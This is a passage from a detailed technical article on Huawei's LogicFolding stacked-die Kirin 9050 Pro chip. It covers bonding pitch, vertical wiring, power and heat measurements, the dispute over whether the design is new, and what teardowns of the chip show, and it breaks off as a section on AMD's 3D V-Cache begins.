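A chip's wiring lies in layers above its transistors, with the finest wires in the lowest layers and the coarsest in the top layer. In hybrid bonding, the copper pads that join the two dies sit above the top layer, so a signal crossing between dies has to pass through all the wiring layers of both.

The pads are also farther apart than the wires below them. Huawei measures this mismatch with the gear ratio:

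gear ratio = bonding pitch / pitch of the top metal wires

The bonding pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring pads. It is 1.5 µm in the Kirin 9050 Pro, and He Tingbo gives the top wires a pitch of about 0.72 µm. The gear ratio is therefore 1.5 / 0.72, or about 2.1. The ideal ratio is about 1, and she recommends staying below 3. That limit would allow a bonding pitch of up to about 2.2 µm, which she rounds down to 2 µm.

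When the ratio is high, there are many wires for few pads. Some wires have to run sideways to reach a free pad, and these detours add back the length that folding was supposed to save. Designers then have little choice but to divide the chip into large functional blocks and put each block entirely on one die, as 经济观察报 explains. Below a ratio of 3, they can split much smaller units. Near 1, a wire can go almost straight up, and designers can treat the other die much like another metal layer.

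TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* describes a stricter condition, in which designers can optimise cell by cell once the bonding pitch matches that of the top wires. The 2026 chip only partly meets this condition. At the density that STEEL Team and colleagues calculated for SMIC's N+3 process, the 1.5 µm square around each pad has room for about 255 transistors, or some 60 simple gates. Even if the pitches matched, each pad would serve about 15 gates. Designers can assign any gate to either tier, but they can't give every gate its own connection to the other tier, so they have to divide the circuit where few wires cross between tiers.

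The five million connections that Huawei advertises would fit into about 11 mm² on a full grid with a 1.5 µm pitch, much less than the area of a flagship phone chip. Huawei either left most of the grid empty or, more plausibly, counted only the connections that carry signals, not those that carry power.

### What the manufacturing has to achieve

Huawei bonds whole wafers together before cutting them into chips. Its partners finish the circuits on both wafers, grind away most of the silicon beneath them and join the copper pads at 300 to 350 °C. Of the alternatives, sequential integration could make the finest connections between the tiers, because the manufacturer builds the second layer of transistors directly on top of the first. But the heat needed to make the upper transistors can damage the lower ones, and 经济观察报 reports that this is still an obstacle to mass production.

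A manufacturer can also cut up one wafer first and place the separate dies on the other. B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University quoted by TechSoda, thinks export controls influenced Huawei's choice to bond whole wafers. He says the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control machines for placing separate dies, while wafer-to-wafer machines are easier to get. However, bonding whole wafers can join a good die to a bad one, whereas a manufacturer that places separate dies can discard the faulty ones first.

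The first requirement is alignment, for which He Tingbo asks for an error of less than 0.5 µm. If each pad were half as wide as the pitch, or 0.75 µm, an error of 0.5 µm would leave a third of the pad's width touching the correct pad and a gap of 0.25 µm to the nearest wrong one. Half a micrometre is one part in 600,000 of the width of a 300 mm wafer, so even slight warping can misalign the pads. TrendForce (2026), citing the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, lists warping and alignment among the problems that need three to five more years of work.

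The stack also needs through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical wires that pass through a die. The two dies lie face to face, with their wiring in the middle of the stack and silicon on the outside, so power and signals from the rest of the phone must pass through the silicon of one die. He Tingbo specifies TSVs less than 1.5 µm wide and less than 6 µm apart, with a keep-out zone of less than 1.5 µm around each where designers can't place transistors. TSVs need to be small because they take space from logic. A round TSV 1.5 µm across covers the area of about 200 transistors, not counting its keep-out zone.

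Some connections will fail, so the design includes spares. The paper gives a TSV failure rate below 100 per million and a repair rate of 99.9%. Huawei doesn't give the number of TSVs, but a chip with 100,000, for example, would have fewer than ten faulty ones on average. If the repair rate applies to each fault separately, at most about one chip in a hundred would still have a fault after repair. The paper also claims a yield of "~100% with smart redundancy", which fits this estimate if "yield" refers to the connections. It can't refer to finished chips, because ordinary defects in either die can still ruin a chip.

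### How much of the design Huawei folded

He Tingbo calls the 2026 version "deliberately conservative". Huawei folded only selected critical paths and left the rest of the design flat, which limits how far the results for one core apply to the whole chip. If that core has 30% less wire because Huawei folded most of the core, the reduction is probably smaller in other parts of the chip.

The TSVs are also conservative. They end just one layer below the top metal, so they take up space in nearly all the wiring layers. Huawei wants later TSVs to stop at the sixth layer, and expects this to free more than 30% of the upper wiring. Bonding at lower temperatures should make it easier to add more tiers. Huawei also plans to use LogicFolding in its Ascend 990 AI chip around 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*.

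Folding a whole chip will depend heavily on electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to place the gates, route the wires and check that signals on every path arrive on time. Existing EDA programs are designed for one flat die. To fold a whole chip, they would have to assign each cell to a tier and check the timing of paths that cross between dies. He Tingbo considers such a toolchain the most important investment of the next decade and says Huawei has early internal tools that give useful results. Lin Meibing, an analyst interviewed by 经济观察报, estimates that Chinese EDA is 5 to 10 years behind its foreign competitors.

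Timing across two dies is difficult because no two wafers are identical. One may have slightly faster transistors than the other, and transistor speed varies more between wafers than within one. In a flat chip, a path and its clock wires tend to speed up or slow down together. In a folded chip, the clock might reach a register through a slow die while the data comes through a fast one, so the data can arrive early enough to overwrite a value before the register has stored it. Slowing the clock doesn't fix this, so designers have to build in extra margin or adjust the finished chip. Huawei's clock-skew adjustment may therefore partly compensate for a problem that folding makes worse.

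### Bonding pitch at TSMC and Intel

Older stacking methods join dies with tiny solder bumps, which work down to a pitch of about 20 µm, according to SemiAnalysis. Hybrid bonding allows a much finer pitch. SemiAnalysis has also compared Huawei's pitch with those of two other hybrid-bonding technologies, TSMC's SoIC and Intel's Foveros Direct. The TSMC and Intel figures below are second-hand, taken from gentic.news' *Huawei Hits 1.5µm Bond Pitch in Kirin 2026 Chips, Beats TSMC*, an AI-written summary of that comparison. The last two columns follow from the pitch, assuming a full square grid and the density of N+3.

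| Technology | Pitch | Connections per mm² | Transistors per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder bumps, at their finest | 20 µm | 2,500 | 45,000 |
| Intel Foveros Direct | 9 µm | 12,000 | 9,200 |
| TSMC SoIC | 6 µm | 28,000 | 4,100 |
| Huawei, 2026 | 1.5 µm | 444,000 | 255 |
| Huawei's ideal (gear ratio of 1) | 0.72 µm | 1,930,000 | 59 |

Huawei can fit 16 times as many connections into an area as TSMC and 36 times as many as Intel. gentic.news wrongly gives 16 to 36 times as Huawei's lead over TSMC alone. According to the same article, TSMC will move to a connection pitch of 4.5 µm for products in 2030, while Huawei aims for 1 µm in 2027.

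The companies use their connections for different purposes. With 4,000 or more transistors per connection, it makes sense to stack large blocks that exchange relatively few signals. TSMC and Intel can do this with much better transistors than Huawei's, so they have had less need to split a single path. In *Does Huawei's Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership of Intel*, the technology research firm Futurum still sees a wide gap between them and Huawei in manufacturing sophistication. Futurum notes that TSMC already produces SoIC in high volume, while Intel's Foveros Direct is only entering production.

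Others have bonded chips in the laboratory at pitches finer than Huawei's 1.5 µm. LaPedus reports that the French research institute CEA-Leti has shown a working test device with a 1 µm pitch. CEA-Leti placed separate dies on a wafer, which requires aligning each die individually. Huawei's lead over TSMC and Intel is therefore in the bonding pitch of the processors it ships.

### The dispute over novelty

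In his TechInsights commentary, Hutcheson finds "little new" in Huawei's announcement and argues that the company has "simply rebranded advanced packaging as LogicFolding". He writes that engineers have had such ideas for five decades, but that heat and cost kept them from catching on. He adds that IBM and the Belgian research centre imec had already worked on stacking logic.

LogicFolding has several precedents. According to Caixin Global (2026), Intel's Lakefield processor stacked its dies but failed commercially because of problems with heat and cost, appearing in only two consumer products before it left the market in 2021. That same year, AMD began selling processors with an extra die of cache memory on top. In 2024 imec introduced a programme called CMOS 2.0, and *CMOS 2.0 is Advancing Semiconductor Scaling* (Nenni, 2025) describes its work on wafer-to-wafer bonding. The aim is "effectively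 one large die assembled vertically" (Semiconductor Engineering, *CMOS 2.0*), which is very close to Huawei's description of two tiers that designers can treat as one continuous fabric.

Huawei bases its case for novelty on splitting the logic itself. He Tingbo describes placing the gates of a single critical path on both dies. The finished circuit needs both dies for every step of the calculation. AMD's extra cache, by contrast, is a complete block of memory, and the processor below it would work without it. TechSoda, citing a report by O'Daily, also contrasts the two methods and calls Huawei's a far greater engineering challenge.

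Hutcheson largely accepts this distinction. In the interview with LaPedus, he repeats that the concept isn't new but calls the execution "really new". He says Western companies have mostly used stacking to combine separate chips in one package, while still designing each SoC on a flat plane. Huawei's "significant difference" is that it lays out the critical timing paths in three dimensions. He expects the result to be good enough, though not the best in its class, and calls it a wake-up call for Western makers of EDA software. The dispute is therefore smaller than his first comments suggest. Huawei's contribution was to put logic split in this way into a product, since stacking and the goal of a vertical SoC already existed.

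Other critics focus on what Huawei's method can achieve. In *The Truth Behind Huawei's 1.4nm LogicFolding Claim*, a post on the industry forum SemiWiki, Nenni thinks it makes sense for a company with limited access to smaller transistors to seek progress elsewhere, but treats the claim to jump ahead as a separate matter. According to SemiWiki, Jensen Huang, head of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, called the approach a very good technology because it can multiply the number of transistors without shrinking them. But he said it was no threat to TSMC, which has worked on stacking and hybrid bonding for years. Huang was praising stacking in general, so his comments don't settle whether splitting individual paths is worthwhile.

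In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm would license the patents behind LogicFolding (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). This counts in Huawei's favour because Qualcomm competes with Huawei's chip designers and can buy chips from TSMC. But companies also license patents to avoid lawsuits, so a licence alone doesn't show that Qualcomm will build folded chips or that the idea began with Huawei. Downing also reports that a teardown showed the lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits. That looks more like the stacking of whole blocks that Huawei says it has gone beyond.

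## Huawei's own measurements of speed, power and heat

Huawei published its measurements of the chip, which it called Kirin 2026, in three rounds. He Tingbo's May paper reported the main gains but almost no test conditions. Her July revision added voltages and a temperature. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, which she posted on 4 September, gave separate power figures for several parts of the chip. The baseline is the Kirin 9030 Pro, which Huawei says uses the same manufacturing process. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of folding better than most of the launch percentages do, although Huawei also redesigned some of the circuits it folded.

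### Clock speed at a fixed voltage

The prime core's maximum clock rose from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz, or 12.7%. The July paper gives the conditions as room temperature and 1.1 V, according to the Chinese translation by ZeR0 (2026), in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文*. Almost any chip runs faster at a higher voltage, but Huawei got the extra speed without raising it.

At a briefing in October, Xu Songyu, who manages Huawei's phone chips, attributed some of the speed to folding. The core's typical critical paths run between its logic and its L1 and L2 caches, the small memories that hold the data it needs next. Folding lets designers spread these circuits over both tiers and connect them vertically, according to 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*.

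He Tingbo reports that SRAM, the memory used in caches, became over 40% faster, but gives no voltage or temperature for that gain. The core's clock could still rise by only 13%, because many of the core's paths contain no memory.

### The 41% power cut and the "62.5% area"

The best-documented power figure is for the prime core. According to 经济观察报, Huawei lowered the new chip's voltage until its performance matched that of the Kirin 9030 Pro, then compared their power. *华为“韬定律”V2版正式发布，在AI算力领域将“大展拳脚”* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that at 25 °C the voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 V and power fell by 41%. Deng (2026) gives the same temperature, final voltage and power reduction in *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*.

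Huawei has described this result in two conflicting ways. The May paper said power efficiency improved by 41%, which would mean 41% more work for the same energy, or 29% less power for the same work. The July paper says power fell by 41%, which is equivalent to 69% more work for the same energy. The 0.59 in the July paper's table supports the 41% drop in power. But that paper's summary box kept the May wording, and Yicai Global was still reporting a 41% efficiency gain in October.

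The size of the saving also depends on the workload. According to Zhou, the September paper gives 41% for an internal Huawei test but only 23% for Geekbench 6, a benchmark app that runs a mix of everyday tasks. Phone owners will probably see a saving closer to the lower figure. 25 °C is also cool for a phone chip, and a warmer chip leaks more current, so the saving in a phone under load could be different.

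The July table also lists an area of 62.5% relative to the old chip. 羊城晚报 and 经济观察报 read this as the area of the whole chip, while TechSoda called it the "core die area". The figure is almost certainly the footprint of the prime core alone, because in ZeR0's translation He Tingbo introduces the table as part of a detailed evaluation of that core. The power and area figures must also describe the same piece of silicon, since dividing the power (0.59) by the area (0.625) gives 0.944, which exactly matches the 5.6% fall in power density that Huawei reports.

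### Why engineers expected a stacked chip to overheat

Nearly all the electrical power a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave through the chip's surfaces. If two stacked dies each produce as much heat as a flat chip of the same size, the stack has twice the flat chip's power density, which is the heat produced per unit of footprint.

The lower tier also cools less well than the upper one, because its heat has to pass through the upper tier to escape. The insulating oxide around the wires between the tiers conducts heat much less well than silicon. If the heat can't escape fast enough, the transistors get hotter and leak more current, which produces still more heat, and the phone has to slow the chip down.

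He Tingbo doesn't dispute any of this, but she argues that a folded chip can produce less heat because chips use most of their energy to move data, not to compute. In the September paper's abstract, she compares this to a working day in which it is "the travel that burns the majority of the energy".

The standard formula for switching power explains the argument:

P = α × C × V² × f

C is the capacitance of the wires and transistors that switch, V is the voltage, f is the clock frequency, and α is the share of the circuit that switches in a given clock cycle. Zhou reports that switching accounts for about 90% of a phone chip's power under typical use, and that on modern processes the wires contribute more capacitance than the transistors. Shorter wires therefore reduce C.

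The clock network benefits especially, because it switches every cycle while most other circuits are idle much of the time. In one block of the chip, the clock wiring became 28% shorter and the number of clock buffers fell from 43,600 to 19,000.

The share of energy that goes into moving data is less certain. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026), citing STAR Market Daily, puts it at more than 80% for a module of a phone chip. But in May He Tingbo used "over 80%" for a large AI cluster, where data travels between thousands of chips. Tian Feng, who heads a Chinese research institute, also applied the figure to AI clusters when discussing the September paper with Shanghai Securities News. Some reports may have taken the figure from one setting and applied it to the other.

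Even if wires use 80% of a phone chip's energy, shorter wires can't directly explain savings of 41% or more. The September paper reports that wires in typical cores became about 20% shorter, which would save about 16% of the chip's energy at the same voltage. Most of the reported savings must come from something else, probably lower voltage, because power depends on the square of voltage.

### Power for the same work, part by part

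The table below combines the July and September results. TOPS means trillions of operations per second, and the DSP is a digital signal processor, which handles streams of data such as sound. The figures for graphics and for the prime core's clock speed come from a Chinese financial news site's account of the September paper. The NPU's footprint is calculated from its power and power density.

| Part | Work held constant | Voltage | Clock | Power | Footprint | Power density |
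|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime core | internal test | 1.1 → 0.9 V | −9% | −41% | −37.5% | −5.6% |
| Graphics | 61 frames per second | about 0.2 V lower | not given | −58% | not given | not given |
| NPU | 29 TOPS | 0.85 → 0.55 V | −63% | −66% | +26% | −73% |
| DSP | same task | not given | not given | −25% | −40% | +24% |

Huawei claimed a 45% cut in graphics power in its launch material, according to 雷峰网, compared with 58% in the paper. The cut in NPU power was 66% in both. Different games or settings could easily explain the difference in the graphics figures.

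### How the NPU saves 66%

The NPU has the largest saving, and the published details are enough to work out where the saving came from. The calculation below is an estimate, not something Huawei published. It ignores leakage and assumes that each computing unit does the same amount of work per clock cycle in both chips.

The new NPU does the same work as the old one at a 63% lower clock speed, so it has to do about 2.7 times (1 / 0.37) as much work in each cycle, which requires about 2.7 times as many units. This agrees with Zhou's report that the old NPU had one big core and two small efficiency cores, while the new one has four big cores. If a small core does about a quarter of the work of a big one, the new cores can together do about 2.7 times as much work per cycle as the old ones.

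With many more units working, each can run slowly, and slower circuits need less voltage. Lowering the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 V multiplies power by (0.55 / 0.85)², or 0.42. That alone cuts power by 58%, out of a reported total cut of 66%. The slower clock doesn't reduce power further, because 2.7 times the hardware at 0.37 of the speed switches about as often in total.

To get from 0.42 to the reported 0.34, the NPU must also use about 19% less energy per operation at a given voltage. Shorter wires could plausibly explain this saving, which is close to the 16% estimated above, and the redesigned cores may have helped too. The 19% figure is rough because of leakage. A bigger NPU probably leaks more, and if so, switching energy fell by more than 19%.

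The amount of silicon this took can be calculated from the power and power density. Power fell to 0.34 of its old value and power density to 0.27, so the footprint must have grown to 0.34 / 0.27, or 1.26 times the old one. Two tiers of that size contain about 2.5 times as much silicon as before, which is close to the 2.7-fold increase in units. The total is the same whether Huawei split the computing units between the tiers or put them on one and their memory on the other.

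So much of the NPU's power saving comes from adding silicon and running it slowly. Chip designers have long used this method, and it would also work on a flat chip, but the NPU would take up about two and a half times as much of the die. Folding increased its footprint by only a quarter, but required a second wafer. Tian Feng similarly attributes half or more of the chip's power savings to lower voltage.

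The test conditions also favour the new NPU. Its maximum is 70 TOPS, which Huawei says is 141% more than the old NPU's, so the old maximum must have been 29 TOPS. Huawei compared the old NPU at full speed, where chips are least efficient, with the new one at about 41% of its capacity. That's a fair comparison for a job that needs 29 TOPS. For lighter jobs, the old NPU could also run slower and at a lower voltage, so the saving would probably be smaller.

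### Why the prime core saves less

A processor core can't save power in this way, because much of its work has to happen in sequence. Zhou compares the limit to Amdahl's law, the rule that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. Four slow cores can share the work of recognising an image, but they can't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

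Voltage still accounts for most of the prime core's saving. Lowering it from 1.1 to 0.9 V multiplies power by (0.9 / 1.1)², or 0.67, which provides about 33 of the 41 percentage points. The other 8 points require about 12% less energy for the same work at a given voltage. Shorter wires could explain a reduction of that size too.

Huawei could lower the voltage this far because the new core has speed to spare, only part of which comes from its faster clock. The core matches the old one's performance at a 9% lower clock, about 2.5 GHz, so it does about 10% more work per cycle. This fits the launch figures 雷峰网 reports, 25% more processor performance from a 12.7% faster clock, which would be 11% more work per cycle if the 25% is for a single core. Folding may have contributed to this gain by making the caches faster, but 雷峰网 also mentions a new core architecture. Roughly half of the spare speed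 could therefore have come from ordinary design changes that would also work in a flat chip.

Huawei gives the graphics processor's voltage drop but not its starting voltage. If the old processor ran at 0.85 V, like the NPU, a drop of 0.2 V would account for about 42 of the 58 points. The new processor also has twice the graphics units and cache, so it can do the same work at a slower clock and fetch less data from the phone's main memory.

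Zhou reads the differences between the parts as a "fingerprint" of data movement, since the parts that move the most data save the most. But those parts may also have received the most extra hardware, which could explain their savings instead. The DSP supports this second explanation. It processes data in bulk, much as the NPU does, but saved only 25%. Huawei shrank its footprint by 40%, so even if it fills both tiers, it has only about 1.2 times as much silicon as before, compared with 2.5 times for the NPU.

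### What happens at full speed

All these savings depend on Huawei using the time it gained to lower the voltage. He Tingbo warns in the September paper that power can go up if designers use all the time they save to run the clock faster.

Estimating roughly from the switching-power formula, the new prime core should draw about 9% more power at 3.1 GHz and 1.1 V than the old one did at 2.75 GHz. Its footprint is 62.5% as large, so its power density would be about 75% higher. The same calculation for the new NPU, which reaches 70 TOPS at 0.7 V, gives about 33% more power than the old NPU at its maximum and a power density about 5% higher. These estimates again ignore leakage and assume the chip switches as much capacitance per cycle as in the equal-performance tests.

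The prime core produces slightly less heat per square millimetre when it matches the old chip's performance, but probably much more at full speed. Phones usually run their fastest core at full speed only for short bursts, such as opening an app, so the chip may be able to absorb the extra heat, though a long game or video export is a harder test.

Huawei also tried to limit hot spots through the chip's layout. The July paper says Huawei's designers avoided folding high-power circuits and kept high-power blocks apart. They put the hottest blocks where heat escapes most easily, according to 快科技's *3D堆叠不会烧！华为韬定律用实测数据反驳3D堆叠发热论* (2026).

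This is hard to reconcile with a folded prime core, since a phone's fastest core is usually one of its hottest parts. Perhaps Huawei kept most of the hot logic on one tier and put the cooler cache on the other. That would fit Xu's account of critical paths between the core and its caches, and would still shrink the core's footprint.

A careless fold can make a hot spot worse even when total power falls, as happened with the DSP. The folded DSP uses 25% less power than the flat original but takes up 40% less area, so its power density is about a quarter higher. He Tingbo included this result in a paper meant to calm fears about heat, which makes the rest of the paper somewhat more credible. She says Huawei fixed the problem in the next generation with a redesigned DSP that uses 47% less power than the flat original and has a lower power density.

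Power density is only a proxy for temperature, which also depends on the phone's cooling and on how far heat has to travel inside the stack. ChinaXiv, the preprint server that hosts the paper, says it includes temperature measurements, but press coverage focused on power. After Huawei's October briefing, 雷峰网 concluded that temperatures, hot spots and sustained performance under different loads still had to be tested. Huawei's figures rebut the objection that a folded chip must always run hotter, but they are much weaker evidence of how a phone behaves after half an hour of heavy use.

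### Kirin 2027 and the clock-speed roadmap

Huawei expects the prime core's clock speed to keep rising every year. The figures up to 2029 come from He Tingbo's May paper. The last two come from the July revision, as reported by Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报). The time per cycle is the inverse of the clock speed.

| Year | Clock | Increase | Time per cycle | State of the chip in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
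| 2025 | 2.75 GHz | | 364 ps | on sale |
| 2026 | 3.1 GHz | 13% | 323 ps | working silicon |
| 2027 | 3.39 GHz | 9% | 295 ps | working silicon |
| 2028 | 3.71 GHz | 9% | 270 ps | design |
| 2029 | 4.0 GHz | 8% | 250 ps | design |
| 2030 | 4.3 GHz | 8% | 233 ps | target |
| 2031 | over 5 GHz | over 16% | under 200 ps | target |

The final step is about twice as large as the ones just before it. It comes in the same year as the jump in Huawei's density target and may depend on the same changes, such as a third tier.

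For Kirin 2027, Huawei has to take another 28 picoseconds off the critical path, and it is counting partly on denser connections between the dies. TrendForce reports that test silicon for the chip already has more than 100 million vertical connections and a bonding pitch of 1 µm, which lowers the gear ratio from 2.1 to about 1.4. The 2026 chip has around 50 million connections, of which 10 to 15% carry signals, so the five million in Huawei's advertising are just the signal connections. Within three years, Huawei wants to reach more than 200 million connections and a pitch of 0.72 µm, the same as that of the top metal wires. Zhou gives a longer-term target of 0.48 µm.

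A finer pitch doesn't remove the need to do some work in sequence. He Tingbo expects the processor cores to need three to five more years of design work and better software tools before folding brings them larger power savings. Until then, Huawei can most easily cut power in the NPU and graphics processor, where it can add more circuits and run them at a lower clock speed.

On 13 October 2026 Xu told the briefing in Shanghai that Huawei had Kirin 2027 chips and that all test results so far met expectations. Xu set no upper limit on the number of tiers in later chips and said that each product's needs would decide its clock speed and cache size. Huawei could therefore still lower its 3.39 GHz target to reduce power use. It had samples by May at the latest, which gave it more than four months to find any fault that would require a redesign.

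## What the opened chip shows

Nearly all the measurements so far came from Huawei. Outsiders could start checking them on 12 September 2026, when the Mate XT 2 went on sale for 19,999 yuan and they could buy the chip and cut it open. Kurnal Insights, which analyses and photographs chips, published pictures of the silicon on 30 September, according to IT之家. By 3 October the Chinese technology channel Geekerwan had paid a laboratory to slice a chip open and had made a 3D model of its insides, as Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*.

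Both teardowns show that the chip consists of two stacked dies. But people who have examined the same pictures disagree about how much logic Huawei folded.

### What a die photograph and a cross-section can reveal

To photograph a die, an analyst removes the package with heat or acid, polishes away the wiring, takes many pictures through a light microscope and stitches them together with software. Memory shows up as rectangles with an even grain, because it repeats one cell millions of times. Logic looks mottled. Copies of the same block stand out, so someone who knows the chip has nine processor cores can usually find all nine.

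A stacked chip is harder to examine because the wiring of both dies lies in the middle of the stack. The analyst has to grind through one die to see the other, and probably needs at least two chips to get a clean picture of each die.

A light microscope can't separate details much closer together than about 200 nm, and neighbouring gates in SMIC's N+3 process are 57 nm apart. A die photograph therefore shows areas and a floor plan, but not individual transistors. To estimate a transistor count, analysts need a density figure from another source. For example, *MediaTek Dimensity 9500* (Kurnal, 2025) divides a phone chip into regions with two kinds of standard cell, multiplies each region's area by the density of its cells, and gets about 27 billion transistors. This method assumes that designers packed each region as tightly as the process allows, which they never fully achieve.

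To make a cross-section, a laboratory cuts down through the stack, polishes the cut edge and examines it under an electron microscope. This shows the order of the layers, how the copper pads meet and how wide the vertical wires are. Higher magnification also shows the spacing of gates and fins. But a cross-section covers only one line through the chip, so it can't show the rest of each die.

Commercial laboratories sell floorplan and process analyses as separate reports. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9020 (Huawei Mate 70 Series, N+2) Floorplan Analysis* measures how much of an earlier Kirin die goes to logic, memory, input/output and analogue circuits. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) covers the transistors, contacts and wiring of last year's chip.

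As of early December 2026, neither TechInsights nor SemiAnalysis appears to have published a teardown of the Kirin 9050 Pro. The public evidence is still Kurnal's photographs and Geekerwan's cross-section.

### Two dies of the same size

Each die measures 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or about 120.65 mm². That is slightly smaller than the 122 mm² Kirin 9030S, which IT之家 treats as the previous generation. Huawei's usual baseline is the Kirin 9030 Pro, which has a die of about 140 mm². Compared with that chip, the footprint fell by 14% and the total silicon area rose by 72%, to 241 mm².

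The matching dimensions support Huawei's account that it bonds whole wafers. This method requires the same grid of dies on both wafers, because the manufacturer later saws through them together. A manufacturer that places dies separately can combine different sizes, as AMD did in its first processors with stacked cache, where the cache die was much smaller than the processor die below it. Separately placed dies could also be the same size, so the match isn't proof.

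The two dies that Huawei stacked are identical only in outline. A 快科技 headline calls them identical chips, but the article describes completely different functions for the two.

### Checking the number of bonds

According to Bùi, Geekerwan's cross-section shows copper-to-copper hybrid bonding between the wiring layers of the two dies. This evidence from a chip Huawei had already sold confirms the basic construction described in Huawei's papers.

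Kurnal's dimensions also make it possible to check the number of bonds, which Huawei put at more than 50 million on 10 November. With a bonding pitch of 1.5 µm, each pad takes up a square of 2.25 µm², so the face of the die has room for

120.65 mm² / 2.25 µm² ≈ 53.6 million pads

Fifty million pads would fill 93% of that grid. At a 2 µm pitch, only 30 million would fit. Huawei's count is therefore consistent with its stated pitch and the independently measured area. To confirm the pitch, a laboratory would still have to measure the pads under a microscope.

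Pads cover the whole face, but only 10 to 15% of them carry signals. Many of the others must carry power. Some may be spares, and some may have no electrical function, because manufacturers have to polish the surfaces extremely flat before bonding, and this works best when the copper is spread evenly.

### The area lost to vertical wires

Geekerwan counted about 80,000 TSVs, the vertical wires that carry power and signals from the package substrate (the small circuit board underneath) up through the lower die. There is about one TSV for every 600 bonds, so power must enter through relatively few wires and then spread out.

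According to Bùi, the keep-out zones around the TSVs reduce the lower die's usable area by about 8%, a good deal more than He Tingbo's May paper would suggest. The table shows the share of the lower die that 80,000 TSVs would take up at her upper limits for width, keep-out zone and spacing.

| Basis | Area per TSV | Area for 80,000 | Share of the die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 µm TSV with 1.5 µm clear on every side | 20 µm² | 1.6 mm² | 1.3% |
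| A full square of a 6 µm grid | 36 µm² | 2.9 mm² | 2.4% |
| Geekerwan's 8% | 121 µm² | 9.7 mm² | 8% |

Geekerwan's figures imply that each TSV blocks a square about 11 µm on a side. A narrower definition of "usable area" would close the gap only if it covered less than a third of the die. The paper may give the smallest dimensions the process allows, while Huawei's designers used larger ones in the product. They may also have placed the TSVs in groups, which would make the narrow gaps between them unusable. The 8% may also include space the TSVs block in the wiring layers, or it could be a rough estimate.

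The TSVs also show that the lower die faces the substrate and the compute die is on top, with its bare silicon facing away from the substrate. This agrees with Huawei's statement that it put the hottest blocks where heat escapes most easily, if the phone draws most of the heat out through the top of the package.

### Which process made each die

The usual reading is that SMIC made the compute die on N+3 and the lower die on the older N+2. According to Bùi, the lower die holds cache, input/output interfaces and phase-locked loops, the circuits that generate clock signals. IT之家 says that @Taog_1575, a social media account that 快科技 describes as an industry leaker, inferred the two processes from Kurnal's photographs. Geekerwan's analysis gives the same pair. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes.

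A photograph can't show the process directly, because a standard cell is only 24 nm shorter on N+3 than on N+2, too small a difference for a light microscope to see. But such differences add up over a whole block. 虎嗅网's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), a summary of the SemiAnalysis teardown, reports that SMIC's memory takes up about 19% less area on N+3 than on N+2. A middle-sized processor core shrank by about 22%. Someone who knows the capacity of a cache, or recognises a core from an older Kirin, could infer the process by comparing its area in the photograph with earlier chips. IT之家 doesn't report whether @Taog_1575 did this.

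If so, the inference is shaky. Huawei has changed its core designs, and an unfamiliar cache layout could easily hide a 19% difference or look like one. The area also depends on the type of memory cell. SemiAnalysis unexpectedly found eight-transistor cells in the Kirin 9030 instead of the more compact six-transistor ones. If Huawei changed the cell type again, the area would change even if the process stayed the same.

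The Kirin 9030 also shows how unreliable early guesses can be. Observers speculated for months about whether its process was 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved N+2, until TechInsights measured the chip's structure and identified N+3. Similar measurements would show which process the Kirin 9050 Pro uses. Neighbouring gates are about 6 nm closer together on N+3 than on N+2, a difference an electron microscope can easily measure. Nobody seems to have published these measurements for either die.

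Huawei's description is hard to reconcile with N+2. He Tingbo wrote that the gains came "at a fixed device node", and *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claim of a 55% rise in transistor density at the same process node. The blog longform.social, which explained the design before the chip went on sale, assumed that both wafers were on N+3. Yet if the usual reading is right, SMIC made half the silicon on an older process than the Kirin 9030 Pro's.

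Huawei could still defend the phrase "fixed node". N+2 and N+3 both belong to the 7 nm class, and the phrase may only mean that the new chip uses no process more advanced than the old chip did. In that case, mixing the two processes would slightly strengthen Huawei's argument, because finer lithography can't explain what a second die made on the older process contributes.

An older process makes engineering sense for the lower die's input/output and clock circuits, which gain little from smaller transistors because they handle higher voltages or depend on analogue behaviour. The case is weaker for cache. Memory has almost stopped shrinking at the leading foundries, but SemiAnalysis found that SMIC's memory shrank nearly as much as its logic between N+2 and N+3. Using N+2 would therefore give Huawei less cache capacity than N+3, but SMIC has run N+2 for longer.

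AMD's MI350X accelerator already stacks its compute dies on base dies that TSMC makes on an older process, so 快科技 is wrong to call this pairing of two processes the first of its kind in the global semiconductor industry. According to TechSoda, AMD moved the MI350X's input/output and interconnect circuits into the base die, much as Huawei seems to have done.

Bùi's comparison with foreign processes also overrates SMIC. It puts N+2 roughly level with TSMC's N6 and N+3 slightly above the 6 nm class, but by SemiAnalysis's density figures, N+3, not N+2, is roughly level with N6.

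The compute die is probably made on N+3, because that agrees with Huawei's claim that the node is unchanged and with the process used for the previous chip. The lower die is plausibly made on N+2, but this is inferred from photographs, and nobody has published a measurement that confirms it.

### How 3D V-Cache works

The argument over what Huawei folded starts from a comparison with AMD's 3D V-Cache. A processor core's L1 cache is its smallest and returns data within a few clock cycles, while its L2 cache is bigger and slower. Many chips also have an even bigger, slower L3 cache that several cores share.

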